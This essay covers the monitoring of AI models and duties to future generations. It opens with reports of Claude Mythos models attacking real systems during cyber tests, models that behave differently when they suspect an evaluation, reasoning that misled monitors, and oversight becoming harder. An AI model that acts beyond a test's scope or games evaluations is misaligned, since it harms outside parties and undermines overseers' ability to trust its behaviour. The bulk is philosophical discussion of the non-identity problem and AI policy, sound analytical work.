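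The tests in all four cases should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. AISI, by contrast, deliberately allowed internet access in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted, but calls the incident serious.

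The models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards that protect released products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents better support a narrower point, that a well-funded developer can go seven months without knowing what its own model did. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect behaviour this severe.

Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the old records. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But one kind, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning and reached the same mistaken conclusion, that the incident was a simulation.

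Anthropic recreated the situation to see whether its newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is still high, and it is hard to interpret because the later models took the action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed that companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and that an internal team should check that the problems found have been fixed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

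### Models that suspect a test

The Anthropic models treated real systems as part of an exercise. Developers have worried more about the opposite problem, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test, then differently in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

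A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives a more relevant figure. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice. The share for three other recent models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

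Chinese models also have this problem. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

This makes evidence from real use more valuable, but real use may also become harder to monitor. Many monitors depend on the text in which a model works through a task, and they would be much less effective if models reasoned in a form that people can't read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. It warned that some of this weakening could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many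 of these properties were weakening in the models AISI had tested, some faster than expected. A company may therefore keep a promise to run its present monitors for twenty years even as those monitors detect less each year.

### What else escapes notice

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone else can, so monitoring has to begin before release. At that stage the developer holds all the evidence, and there are no outside users to report problems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that the main oversight of agents working inside these companies now comes from AI monitors, which developers often build from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test, among other things, whether the monitors cover every internal use and whether they would catch a model trying to evade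 them. Apollo Research, the safety group behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Open-weight models create the opposite difficulty, because the developer may have no evidence. A cloud provider can still measure use when a company runs the model on rented computers, but if someone runs it at home, nobody else has a record. The last steps of monitoring fail too, since the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Governments would have to rely on surveys, reports of harm, and traces of the model's output online.

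Some harms never show up as incidents. Suppose a tutoring application helps pupils finish their homework but leaves them slightly worse at writing after five years. The pupils are satisfied, and a detector scanning their conversations would find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, someone would have to follow pupils who used the application and similar pupils who did not, and compare their writing years later. This would take a public body or research group with funding for the whole period, and the company has little reason to pay for it.

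Privacy limits all of this work. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a full record of these conversations would be dangerous in the hands of a thief or a repressive government. Removing names helps only a little. If only one person in a village has a rare disease, a question about it with a time and place attached may identify her. Stein and Dunlop warned that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They noted arguments for limiting the monitoring of use to businesses that run autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. That would protect private conversations but would miss some of the harm done in them.

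### What to keep for later investigators

Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts, which also allowed it to correct its first explanation. In July it had said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. Its researchers later re-ran the models from points in the old transcripts, changed the evidence the models were given, and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

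The researchers needed both transcripts and working copies of the models for that work. Someone investigating a slow harm in 2060 will need the same things from 2026, including the weights of each important version, the software to run it, and the instructions and tools it had. The weights need strong protection against theft for as long as they could be dangerous.

An archive that contains only incidents will mislead its readers. If it holds 90 serious cases from 2026 and 900 from 2036, a researcher can't tell whether the systems became more dangerous, more people used them, or the detectors improved. To find out, she needs the total number of uses, a sample of ordinary uses, and the detectors with their settings. She also needs the alerts that reviewers dismissed, because some dismissals will turn out to be mistakes. The archive should also include each correction with the later tests of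 it, and the problems a company decided not to fix, with the company's reasons.

Companies merge, fail and delete old files to save money, so an institution likely to outlast them should hold at least one copy of those files. To protect users, it could keep only small samples of conversations that users agreed to donate, publish only totals at first, and keep the rest closed for decades, as census offices do with personal returns.

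Some evidence has to come from outside the AI companies, and it has to be collected soon. A researcher in 2060 who wants to know how AI tutors affected children's writing will need a record of how well children wrote before most of them had an AI tutor.

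## Can people who do not yet exist be owed anything?

Keeping model weights, test records and samples of children's writing for an investigator in 2060 costs money now, and many of the people who would benefit have not been born. One argument against paying is that nobody can owe anything to people who do not yet exist. The philosopher Richard De George argued in 1981 that because future generations do not exist now, they cannot be "the present bearer or subject of anything, including rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* quotes him and gives the usual reply, that a right does not have to exist until its holder does.

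Suppose someone buries a bomb under a playground with a fuse that lasts a century. Every child it kills will be born long after the burial, but those children will have a right not to be blown up, and the explosion will violate it. This argument doesn't require that they have the right today. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, makes the same point with the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. He thought distance in time was no better an excuse than distance in space, which wouldn't excuse someone who shot an arrow into a far-off wood and hit a man.

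Not knowing who the children will be doesn't matter either. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), Feinberg argued that remote descendants are about as certain to exist as anything in the future, so the real worry about them is their "present facelessness and namelessness". He compared them to shadowy forms in the distance. Someone who can tell that the forms are human, but not who or how many they are, still has a duty not to throw bombs at them.

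Future people's basic needs are also easy to guess. In *The Futurity Problem* (1978, reprinted in part on the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life site), Gregory Kavka compared the living to a young man saving for old age. The man can't know whether he will want to travel or drink beer when he is old, but he knows he will want food, shelter and good health.

Some philosophers deny that future people have rights against us. On the will theory, having a right means having some control over another person's duty, such as the power to demand its performance or waive it. People born in 2200 will have no such control over anyone alive today. On the interest theory, a person has a right if the duty protects their interests. This better fits the ordinary view that babies have rights, since a baby can't demand or waive anything. But a will theorist can agree that it is wrong to bury a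 bomb that will harm people born in 2200, and disagree only about why.

### How a policy changes who is born

The child in the wood would have walked past unhurt if the glass had not been there. Large policies are often different, because they also affect whether the injured child is born at all. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. It comes from four claims that look harmless one at a time:

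1. A choice between two large policies changes who is born, until eventually nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
2. The people born under the worse policy have lives worth living.
3. A choice is bad for someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. A choice that is bad for nobody is not wrong.

Together they imply that the worse policy wrongs nobody in the distant future, however much lower their quality of life.

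The first claim rests on biology, since each person grew from one egg and one sperm cell. Parfit claimed only that a given person would not have existed if their parents had conceived a month earlier or later. This is cautious, because a delay of seconds would probably let a different sperm cell through. *Persons in Prospect*, by David Velleman, suggests that lower thermostats and fewer showers would be enough to change which couples conceive. Larger policies can affect many more births. The European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parfit thought that one or two centuries after a policy was adopted, everyone in the community would be someone who would not have existed without it. He asked how many of his readers would exist if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

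The second claim is an assumption, but it would hold in many grim futures, because people can be poor, ill or badly governed and still be glad to be alive. The third claim describes how most people, and courts, measure an injury. Sometimes a doctor's negligence leads parents to have a child with an inherited disorder, when good advice would have led them to have a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have rejected the child's own claim in such cases, because that child would not exist without the negligence. Parfit's version of the fourth claim is that what is bad must be bad for someone.

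In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka gave his own version of the problem. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in exchange for $50,000. The child's life is hard but worth living. If the couple had refused the money, they would have conceived at some other time and had a different child. So the contract didn't make the slave worse off, yet Kavka thought that what the couple did was outrageous.

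A government's choice about AI can have the same structure. Suppose a state can let AI systems run its hospitals immediately or after ten years of trials. Starting immediately makes people slightly richer for several decades. But the systems have a fault that appears only when every hospital depends on them, and from about 2200 they withhold treatments that some patients need.

Hurrying also changes who is born. Some hospital clerks lose their jobs ten years sooner and move to other cities, where they marry people they would not have met. Others retrain and have their first child two years later. Maya, born in 2160, has forty good years and then dies because a system refuses her a drug. If the ministers of 2027 had chosen the cautious policy, some of her ancestors would never have met, and the hospitals would have worked well for a population that did not include her. The third claim therefore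 implies that hurrying was not bad for Maya or anyone else in her generation. The fourth implies that it was wrong only if it harmed people who would have existed anyway.

### Which claim to give up

A few writers keep all four. Crespi (2011), a legal scholar, concludes that nobody has ethical obligations to generations so distant that present decisions will have changed the identity of all their members. David Boonin accepts that a policy like hurrying can make things go much worse, but denies that choosing it is wrong. He argues that people often do no wrong when they fail to make things better, as when they decline to give a small sum that would save a distant child.

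Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, considers an energy policy that makes a wealthy society slightly richer but causes a leak of toxic waste five hundred years later, killing tens of thousands of people. Boonin's view implies that choosing this policy is not wrong, a result Boonin calls the "Even More Implausible Conclusion". He accepts it because he thinks every alternative view is worse, so his case depends on whether they are in fact worse.

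Another reply accepts that Maya owes her existence to the policy but denies that this excuses it. When the ministers chose, the chance that Maya in particular would ever live was minute under either policy, so they could not have counted her existence as a likely benefit of hurrying. If that chance was the same either way, and her life would be worse under the hurried policy, then perhaps hurrying was bad for her after all. This is a fair point about what the ministers could know, but it fails in cases that do not depend on chance. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now. If she waited several years, she would conceive from a different egg, so her actual child could not have had the better start that waiting would allow.

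#### Comparing outcomes

Parfit first answered by dropping the fourth claim and comparing the lives in each outcome, regardless of who lives them. Under his principle Q, if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. The girl should therefore wait, and the ministers should choose caution.

Parfit also thought it made no difference whether the sufferers would have existed anyway. In one example, a health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would test pregnant women and cure 1,000 unborn children a year of a disabling condition. The second would test women before pregnancy and advise some to wait two months, so that 1,000 healthy children would be born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the condition. He judged the programmes equally worthwhile. Others give the first more weight because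 it makes particular children better off. On their view, the ministers still have a reason to be cautious for the sake of people in 2200, but a weaker one.

Q applies only when the same number of people would live in either outcome, and a real AI policy would surely change how many people are born. The obvious way to extend Q is to add up everyone's well-being, but this ranks a trillion people whose lives score 1 (barely worth living) above ten billion people whose lives score 80, by 1,000 billion points to 800 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Averaging avoids it but has other odd results. For example, if everyone is living in torment, adding people in slightly milder torment counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

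Q explains why the hurried policy is worse, but it also doesn't identify anyone to whom the ministers owed caution. Parfit later called his reliance on Q "a bad mistake". In the 2017 paper, which was unfinished when he died, he argued that causing someone to have a good life benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, one outcome is worse than another if it benefits people less. Hurrying is therefore worse, because it gives Maya forty years of life when caution would have given someone else eighty.

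#### Rights that the sufferer would not trade

James Woodward accepted the fourth claim but rejected the third, arguing that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right to equal treatment. In the same way, Maya could have a right to working hospitals that the ministers violated, even though she owes them her life. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, also holds that future people's rights can bind the living despite non-identity.

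Parfit objected that people may waive such rights. He recalled a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and did not think she had wronged him. Velleman replied that being glad to be alive is not the same as waiving a right to a decent start. Parfit conceded that future people might not all react as this man did.

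His later objection is harder to answer. Any child Sarah has will die at forty from a disease that causes no earlier trouble. She has a child anyway, and most people think she does nothing wrong. Clare could have a healthy child by waiting two months, but she conceives at once and has a child who will also die at forty. Most people think Clare acts wrongly. Yet she has done to her child what Sarah did to hers. If Sarah violated no right, neither did Clare, and the difference must lie in the healthy child Clare could have had.

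Like Clare, the ministers had a better option. But Maya dies because a machine refuses her treatment, which looks much more like a violation of her rights than an inherited disease does. Rights therefore seem more likely to explain what is wrong with hurrying than what is wrong with Clare's choice.

Rights-based views do less well when future people are comfortable. Suppose that hurrying would leave people in 2200 twice as rich as people today, that caution would have left them ten times as rich, and that hospitals work in both cases. It is hard to see whose rights hurrying violates. A related view, which counts it as harm to bring someone into existence below a decent minimum, has the same problem. A principle that compares outcomes would still give a reason to object to hurrying.

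#### Whoever fills the role

Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, relies on an ambiguity in phrases such as "her child", which can mean one particular child or whichever child she ends up having. Philosophers call the second reading *de dicto*. Clare's choice is worse *de dicto* for "her child", though it is not worse for the particular child she has.

People often have duties to whoever ends up belonging to a group. A landlord who must keep her tenants safe might delay opening a building for a year to fit sprinklers, and so different tenants move in. They may be no safer than they would have been in another building, but she has still fulfilled her duty to her tenants. Ministers could likewise have a duty to the patients of 2200, whoever they turn out to be.

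Parfit considered this reading in 1984 and thought it was a play on words. He compared it to praising a general for always making his the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, and only the first shows skill. In Maya's case, caution would help "the patients of 2200" by replacing them with other people. Hare's approach describes how a conscientious official thinks, but it doesn't explain why the role should matter when nobody who fills it gains anything, unless the people who would otherwise have filled it also count. *Existence*, a reply to Hare and Velleman, reports that Hare does count them. But someone willing to count people who never exist could compare the outcomes directly, as Parfit did.

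#### Principles that anyone could accept

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Rahul Kumar used this theory to argue that the living can wrong future people without harming them. He judges the living by how they treat a type of person, such as anyone who will come to depend on the hospitals that ministers are designing. If the ministers ignore that person's safety, whoever turns out to be that person has a complaint. Similarly, a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has wronged her, even though she is unhurt.

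It is hard to say on what grounds Maya could reject the principle that the ministers followed. Parfit noted that on a narrow version of Scanlon's view, people can reject a principle only if it would be worse for them, and hurrying was not worse for Maya. A contractualist can reply that carelessness is itself a ground for complaint, which seems right if the ministers never looked into the risk. But they might have studied it closely, foreseen the deaths, and gone ahead because nobody who died would have been better off under the other policy. If that is still wrong, carelessness can't fully explain why.

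Each of these answers has a serious drawback, but accepting all four original claims is worse, because together they imply that a society may kill tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living. Parfit worried that the puzzle would do harm in politics. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a 1983 paper in which he wrote that in debates about social policy he would be "tempted to suppress the argument".

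### If nobody comes after

Maya at least existed. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no later person would be left to complain.

Feinberg and Kavka each imagined humanity ending gently, because everyone agrees to have no more children. In Feinberg's version, the whole world converts to a religion that forbids sex. He thought the end of the species would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but that it would violate nobody's rights, because future people have a right to protection if they come to exist but no right to be brought into existence. Kavka also thought that such an agreement would be unfair to nobody.

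An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would kill about eight billion people without their consent, and their deaths are reason enough to prevent it. People disagree about whether the loss of future generations would make it any worse. Some conclude that it wouldn't, and that living people owe it only to one another to prevent extinction. On this view, a disaster that killed everyone would be only slightly worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would kill about 80 million more.

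Parfit thought this badly mistaken. He imagined everyone choosing to give up the ability to have children in order to live for a thousand years. Nobody would be worse off, but he judged that the outcome would probably be much worse than human survival, given what later generations could achieve over millions of years. Longtermists, who give the far future a central place in present decisions, start from a similar judgement. Kavka gave two more modest reasons for wanting humanity to continue. Future lives would contain whatever makes present lives valuable, and people would go on adding to art and science. Neither reason depends on anyone having a complaint, so a person can accept Feinberg's view about rights and still think extinction would be terrible because of what would be lost.

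A further question is whether the happiness of people who might never live counts at all. Jan Narveson held that making people happy is morally good, but that creating happy people is morally neutral. Most people also think it wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly throughout life. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry, because the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to have it, but the happiness it would enjoy is no reason to have it.

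The usual defence is that a miserable child can complain of having been created, but no one exists to complain when a happy child is never conceived. Parfit granted that this defence has force. But he argued that if being created can be bad for a miserable person, it can be good for a happy one, although reasons to avoid causing harm may be stronger than reasons to benefit people.

A strict asymmetry also implies that it would be better if nobody had children. Of the next thousand children born, perhaps 990 will have good lives and ten will have wretched ones. If the ten count against having children and the 990 don't count in favor, then extinction without suffering, which Feinberg calls a tragedy, would be a good result. David Benatar accepts something like this because he holds that coming into existence always harms people. Most defenders of the asymmetry do not want to go that far. They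 can say that good lives outweigh bad ones without giving anyone a reason to create them, but they then have to explain why happiness can offset suffering and yet be no reason to create happy people.

### People who exist already

The non-identity problem is a weaker objection to a commitment that people must renew every year. Maya's birth may have depended on what ministers did in 2027, but not on the hospital inspectors of 2190. If the inspectors ignore a warning about the fault when she is 30, they make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The problem is most serious for choices that nobody can later undo, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights.

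It does not apply to children already born. No policy adopted now can be a condition of their existence, so even Crespi's and Boonin's arguments do not excuse harming them. They will also live through most of the period that the promises about AI are meant to cover. The Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Philosophical Pitfalls of Grounding Duty to Future Generations* notes, in discussing climate change, that children born in the present decade may still be alive at the end of the century. A girl born in December 2026 will be 33 or 34 when the investigator of 2060 opens the archive, and will turn 74 in 2100.

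## Grounds for the duty: fairness, inheritance, trusteeship and power

Even if people alive in 2026 can owe something to people born in 2200, we still need to explain why they do and how much they owe. Economists in one tradition add up everyone's well-being, present and future. Because investments grow and many generations may still come, maximising this total tends to require enormous sacrifices now. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* describes a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the living should save at least two-thirds of everything they produce. Arrow thought this would put an unacceptable strain on them.

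Other arguments don't rely on the sum. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, introduces some of them through the notices found in unstaffed mountain huts. Depending on the notice, walkers are to leave the hut clean, as clean as they would have liked to find it, or as clean as it was when they arrived. Walkers who arrive at a filthy hut must do a lot of cleaning under the first two notices and none under the third.

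### What each generation would want from the last

John Rawls's theory of saving resembles the notice asking walkers to leave the hut as they would have liked to find it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles self-interested people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own wealth, talents or position. They know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Nothing they agree on can change whether their ancestors saved, so they would save nothing for their successors.

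Rawls first avoided this result by treating the people behind the veil as representatives of "family lines" who care about their descendants. In *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, Picchio (2024) recounts the philosopher Jane English's objection that Rawls had built the answer into his premises. Rawls came to agree. In *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, Pontin (2019) reports that he also credited conversations with Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit. In his later work, the people behind the veil have no special concern for other generations, but they may choose only a rule that "they must want all previous generations to have followed".

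The first generation to save, though, inherits nothing in return. In Picchio's example, every generation has a living standard of 2 if nobody saves. If they all save, the first generation has 1, the second has 3, and all later ones have 5. Very cautious people would refuse to save in case they turned out to be the first. Picchio replies that such caution makes sense only when the worst outcome is intolerable. Rawls's rule requires little saving from poor generations, so people behind the veil of ignorance can reasonably gamble on having been born later.

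Mogensen questions whether it is clear what people would "want" their ancestors to have done. If they want as much saving as possible, Rawls's rule demands the sacrifices he hoped to avoid. They might also want whatever pattern of saving led to their own births, which raises the non-identity problem again. Mogensen suggests that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what other generations chose. Deciding to save would then be good news about their inheritance, even though it can't cause their ancestors to have saved.

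Rawls never set a savings rate, but he thought a society should save more as it grows richer, until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation need only maintain those institutions and the wealth they depend on. This duty still takes priority over raising the incomes of the poorest people now alive.

Under Rawls's theory, a rich democracy would have to hand on working courts, elections and public services, and pay for safety research and monitoring where AI could undermine them. It would not have to make people in 2100 richer. The theory is about a society's main institutions, so it requires less of an AI developer, which would mainly have to obey fair rules and avoid weakening the institutions that make them.

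### Repaying the dead by providing for the unborn

The political philosopher Brian Barry discussed the idea that each generation returns what it received from the last by providing for the next. Gosseries divides this idea into two claims. The first is that the living owe their successors something because they received something from their predecessors. The second is that they must pass on at least as much as they inherited, counting knowledge, institutions and culture as well as money and buildings.

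A gift doesn't normally create a debt: someone who receives a book they didn't ask for need not buy one for a stranger. Gosseries answers that a generation that kept its whole inheritance would be like a passenger riding without a ticket on a railway that all earlier passengers paid for.

It is harder to explain why the living should owe the dead anything. In criticizing Rawls's later theory, Barry argued that nobody can make past people better off than they were, so it is absurd to call our relations with them just or unjust. Pontin thinks looking backwards has a practical advantage, because people can find out what their ancestors left them, while the needs of people in 2200 are partly a guess.

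Gosseries also points out that every generation is a "first generation" with respect to the things it invents. If AI were entirely a new invention, people now alive might be free to do as they liked with it. But developers train language models partly on the writing of people now dead, using mathematics and computing that earlier generations worked out. A company that has drawn so heavily on a common inheritance can't plausibly treat its product as wholly its own creation.

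On this argument, a government would have to compare what it hands on with what it received. This is another reason to record how well children wrote before they had AI tutors. A developer would have to avoid eroding the skills that its products draw on. If its models took over the junior work that programmers or doctors used to learn from, it would have to help provide another way to train them.

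However, reciprocity can't be the whole of justice. Gosseries gives the example of a person with severe disabilities who will give society less than she receives. Most people think they owe her care anyway. A generation that happened to inherit a badly damaged world should likewise owe care to its successors.

### Trustees without a trust deed

In his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, Edmund Burke described society as a partnership of the living, the dead and "those who are to be born". He concluded that no generation may tear down inherited institutions as if it owned them.

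The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss developed a similar idea for international law. Brown Weiss (1990) observed in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* that people had always been able to ruin a region. Ancient farmers turned large parts of the Tigris and Euphrates valley into desert by irrigating without proper drainage. She wrote that people now had a new power to change the whole planet irreversibly. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* restates her view that each generation is both a trustee of the Earth for later ones and a beneficiary entitled to use it.

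A legal trust usually begins when an owner hands property to a trustee and states what it is for. Nobody did this with the Earth or with AI, so calling the living "trustees" assumes the duty that needs explaining. Brown Weiss appeals to teachings about generations that nearly all cultures share. This shows many people believe in the duty, but they could all be mistaken.

Trusteeship is more useful as a guide to behaviour once another argument has established the duty. Trustees for future beneficiaries may typically spend the income from a fund but must preserve its capital. They must also keep accounts, and may not profit from their position without permission.

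A developer that presents itself as a guardian of humanity's future has trouble meeting the rule against self-enrichment, because it profits from the decisions it would make as trustee and the unborn can't give it permission. If it takes the comparison seriously, it should open its safety records to external auditors and let someone who does not profit decide how much risk is acceptable. A government has its own conflict of interest, because it may want faster growth before the next election. It could at least publish regular accounts of the risks and resources it is leaving to future generations.

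### What the living need from their successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought many of their activities would then seem pointless to them. A cancer researcher, for example, might abandon work that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler expected similar despair if nobody died early but no more children were born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "afterlife conjecture", where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death.

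If Scheffler's argument is only about the mood of the living, it gives them a reason to hide a coming catastrophe as well as to prevent it. Few people despair at knowing that humanity will end some day, so perhaps the prospect of a few more generations is enough to prevent despair. Scheffler can reply that the despair reveals a concern for successors that people already have, since someone who cared only about feeling cheerful would have no reason to mind what happened after their death.

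People also need successors for commercial reasons. Lenders paid for most of the Channel Tunnel, and investors waited until 2009, fifteen years after it opened, for their first dividend. The project made financial sense partly because people not yet born would pay to use it. But lenders need those people only to be able to pay, which they could do without being free or happy.

Scheffler's argument gives governments a reason to treat extinction as a problem for today's voters, and so to fund research into preventing it. It also gives a developer's staff a reason of their own to care, since a catastrophe would make much of their work pointless. The argument is less useful for judging how good later lives ought to be.

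### Jonas and the bad forecast

Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics dealt mainly with people nearby because people could do little to affect anyone farther away. He thought modern technology had changed this, and that responsibility should grow with power. His model was a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who can offer nothing in return but whose need alone obliges the parent to care for it. He concluded that people must act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life.

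Nobody can predict the effects of a new technology well, so Jonas added a "heuristics of fear": when the survival or nature of humanity is at stake, people should give forecasts of harm more weight than forecasts of benefit. They may gamble with their own property, and perhaps their own lives, but not with humanity's existence.

However, frightening forecasts are easy to produce and can support opposite policies. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, note that advanced AI could take over the world, but could also help to deal with pandemics and global warming. Delaying it would reduce the danger of a takeover but prolong the other two. If both forecasts end in disaster, a minister cannot use Jonas's rule to choose between them.

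The minister could reduce the other dangers by other means, which Owe and Baum suggest would buy time to develop advanced AI carefully. A follower of Jonas could also insist that a forecast describe a plausible route to the disaster. But even a plausible route may be extremely unlikely, so the minister will eventually have to estimate probabilities.

Jonas's rule would still shift the burden of proof to developers, who could not defend a new system by saying that nobody had yet shown it to be dangerous. A government would pay people to work out how the system could go catastrophically wrong, and would expect the developer to answer their concerns before going ahead.

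### Power over people who cannot answer back

Mogensen writes that the living hold "immense unchecked power" over most of the people who will ever live. The unborn can't shift this power the way contemporaries can, for example when workers strike or a small country finds allies.

Using such power can wrong people even when it leaves them comfortable. Colonial subjects had a complaint even against a governor who built good roads, because they had no say in his rule and no lawful way to remove him. A generation may similarly wrong its successors by fixing conditions they cannot change. The successors would have this complaint even if they were rich, and even if they would never have existed under another policy.

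The complaint is about arrangements that later people would have good reason to change but can't. Influence alone can't be the wrong, because every generation shapes the next, and parents could not raise children without influencing them. Nobody chooses their first language, but people can alter it or learn another. Decisions about AI differ greatly in how easily later people could change them.

| Decision | Could later people undo it? |
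|---|---|
| Adopting an AI product in schools or hospitals | Usually, if other products or trained staff remain available |
| Passing an AI law or setting a technical standard | Yes, though at growing cost as others come to rely on it |
| Letting a skill die out because AI does the work | Slowly, and with more difficulty once the last experts have died |
| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | They could not recall it, but better defences might make it less harmful |
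| Failing to record how people lived and worked before AI | No |
| Using AI to let rulers govern without human soldiers or officials | Perhaps not, because nobody would be left in a position to refuse orders |
| Causing human extinction | No |

The ruler in the table does not have to be cruel. Past rulers depended on many people who could disobey. A government that no longer needed those people could make its own values permanent.

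Suppose two governments both put AI tutors in every school. One has the tutors teach its own idea of a good life and makes the system very hard for later parliaments to change. The other keeps the power to retrain the tutors or turn them off, and employs enough human teachers to run the schools without them. The second government also acts on a value, that people should be able to choose for themselves. Its successors can reject that value, even by adopting the first government's system, but the first government's successors may be unable to reject its idea of a good life.

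No government can keep every option open. If it delays a medical AI system for ten years of trials, it can still reject the system, but some patients who could have been saved will die, which is also irreversible. A reasonable priority is to protect what people would need to correct almost any other mistake. They have to be alive, know what happened, be free to argue about it, and be able to replace their rulers and switch off their machines.

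This argument also limits long-term commitments. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not deplete it. He inferred that no generation may bind the next, and proposed that laws lapse after 19 years. A thirty-year fund for AI monitoring would bind taxpayers who never voted for it. The fund is easier to defend if they can end it and if it is meant to protect their ability to choose.

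A government persuaded by the argument from power would ask how later governments could reverse each major AI decision, and would demand much stronger evidence before making one they couldn't reverse. A developer persuaded by it would release models in stages, keep the ability to withdraw them, and hold back the weights of any model whose dangers it did not yet understand.

### The present poor, and what later people will want

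Critics of longtermism fear that concern for vast numbers of future people will draw money and attention away from people who are poor or sick today. At the extreme, someone might use those numbers to excuse harming the living. Arguments that do not depend on adding up people's welfare carry less of this risk, but the commitments they support still compete for public money, and Rawls put saving ahead of raising the lowest present incomes.

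One answer is to guarantee everyone, now and later, a decent minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which future people cannot reasonably claim a trivial improvement if providing it would push living people below that minimum. Rich companies and taxpayers should then pay for AI safety. Barry's *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?* argues that the principles that support redistribution within a country also support it between countries. A rich state that accepts duties to future people would therefore struggle to explain why it owes nothing to the poor abroad.

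Later people may also be richer and better informed, as people today are compared with their ancestors. This is a good reason to leave ordinary problems to them, since they may solve those problems more cheaply. But money can't recover a lost record or recall a published model. Their wealth may also depend on whether people now alive avoid a catastrophe.

It is also hard to know what future people will want. Pontin quotes Ted Benton's warning that what now seems essential may become useless because of future technologies. Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, argues that we owe later people equal opportunities to live well, and that satisfied preferences are a poor measure because people adapt to a damaged world. Children who have only ever had AI tutors, for example, may be content with them and still have lost something.

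### What a company may do in humanity's name

Nobody elected AI developers to act for humanity. Owe and Baum want the AI field to give high priority to the astronomically distant future, including the expansion of civilisation into space. A company that treated that priority as permission to choose humanity's future would be exercising the kind of unchecked power that future generations could complain about.

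A company needs no public mandate to avoid endangering people. A chemical firm may repair a leaking tank on its own authority, and an AI developer may likewise test its models, pay for research into their faults and hold back a dangerous release. But the developer has no authority to decide which values should govern later generations, or to risk everyone's survival to stay ahead of a rival.

AI ethics principles have given little attention to future people. Owe and Baum examined 84 sets of these principles and found that 11 mentioned sustainability and only two of those 11 referred to "future generations". Of the 82 research papers on AI and sustainability that they found in September 2021, seven used the phrase. These counts could miss documents that protect future people under another heading, such as safety, without mentioning sustainability.

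### Whether those who create a risk owe more

A passer-by who notices a leaking chemical tank should warn someone, but the tank's owner has to stop the leak, clean the river and compensate the people downstream. The owner owes more because he created the danger, profits from the tank and is best placed to control it. A frontier AI developer owes more than a bystander for the same reasons.

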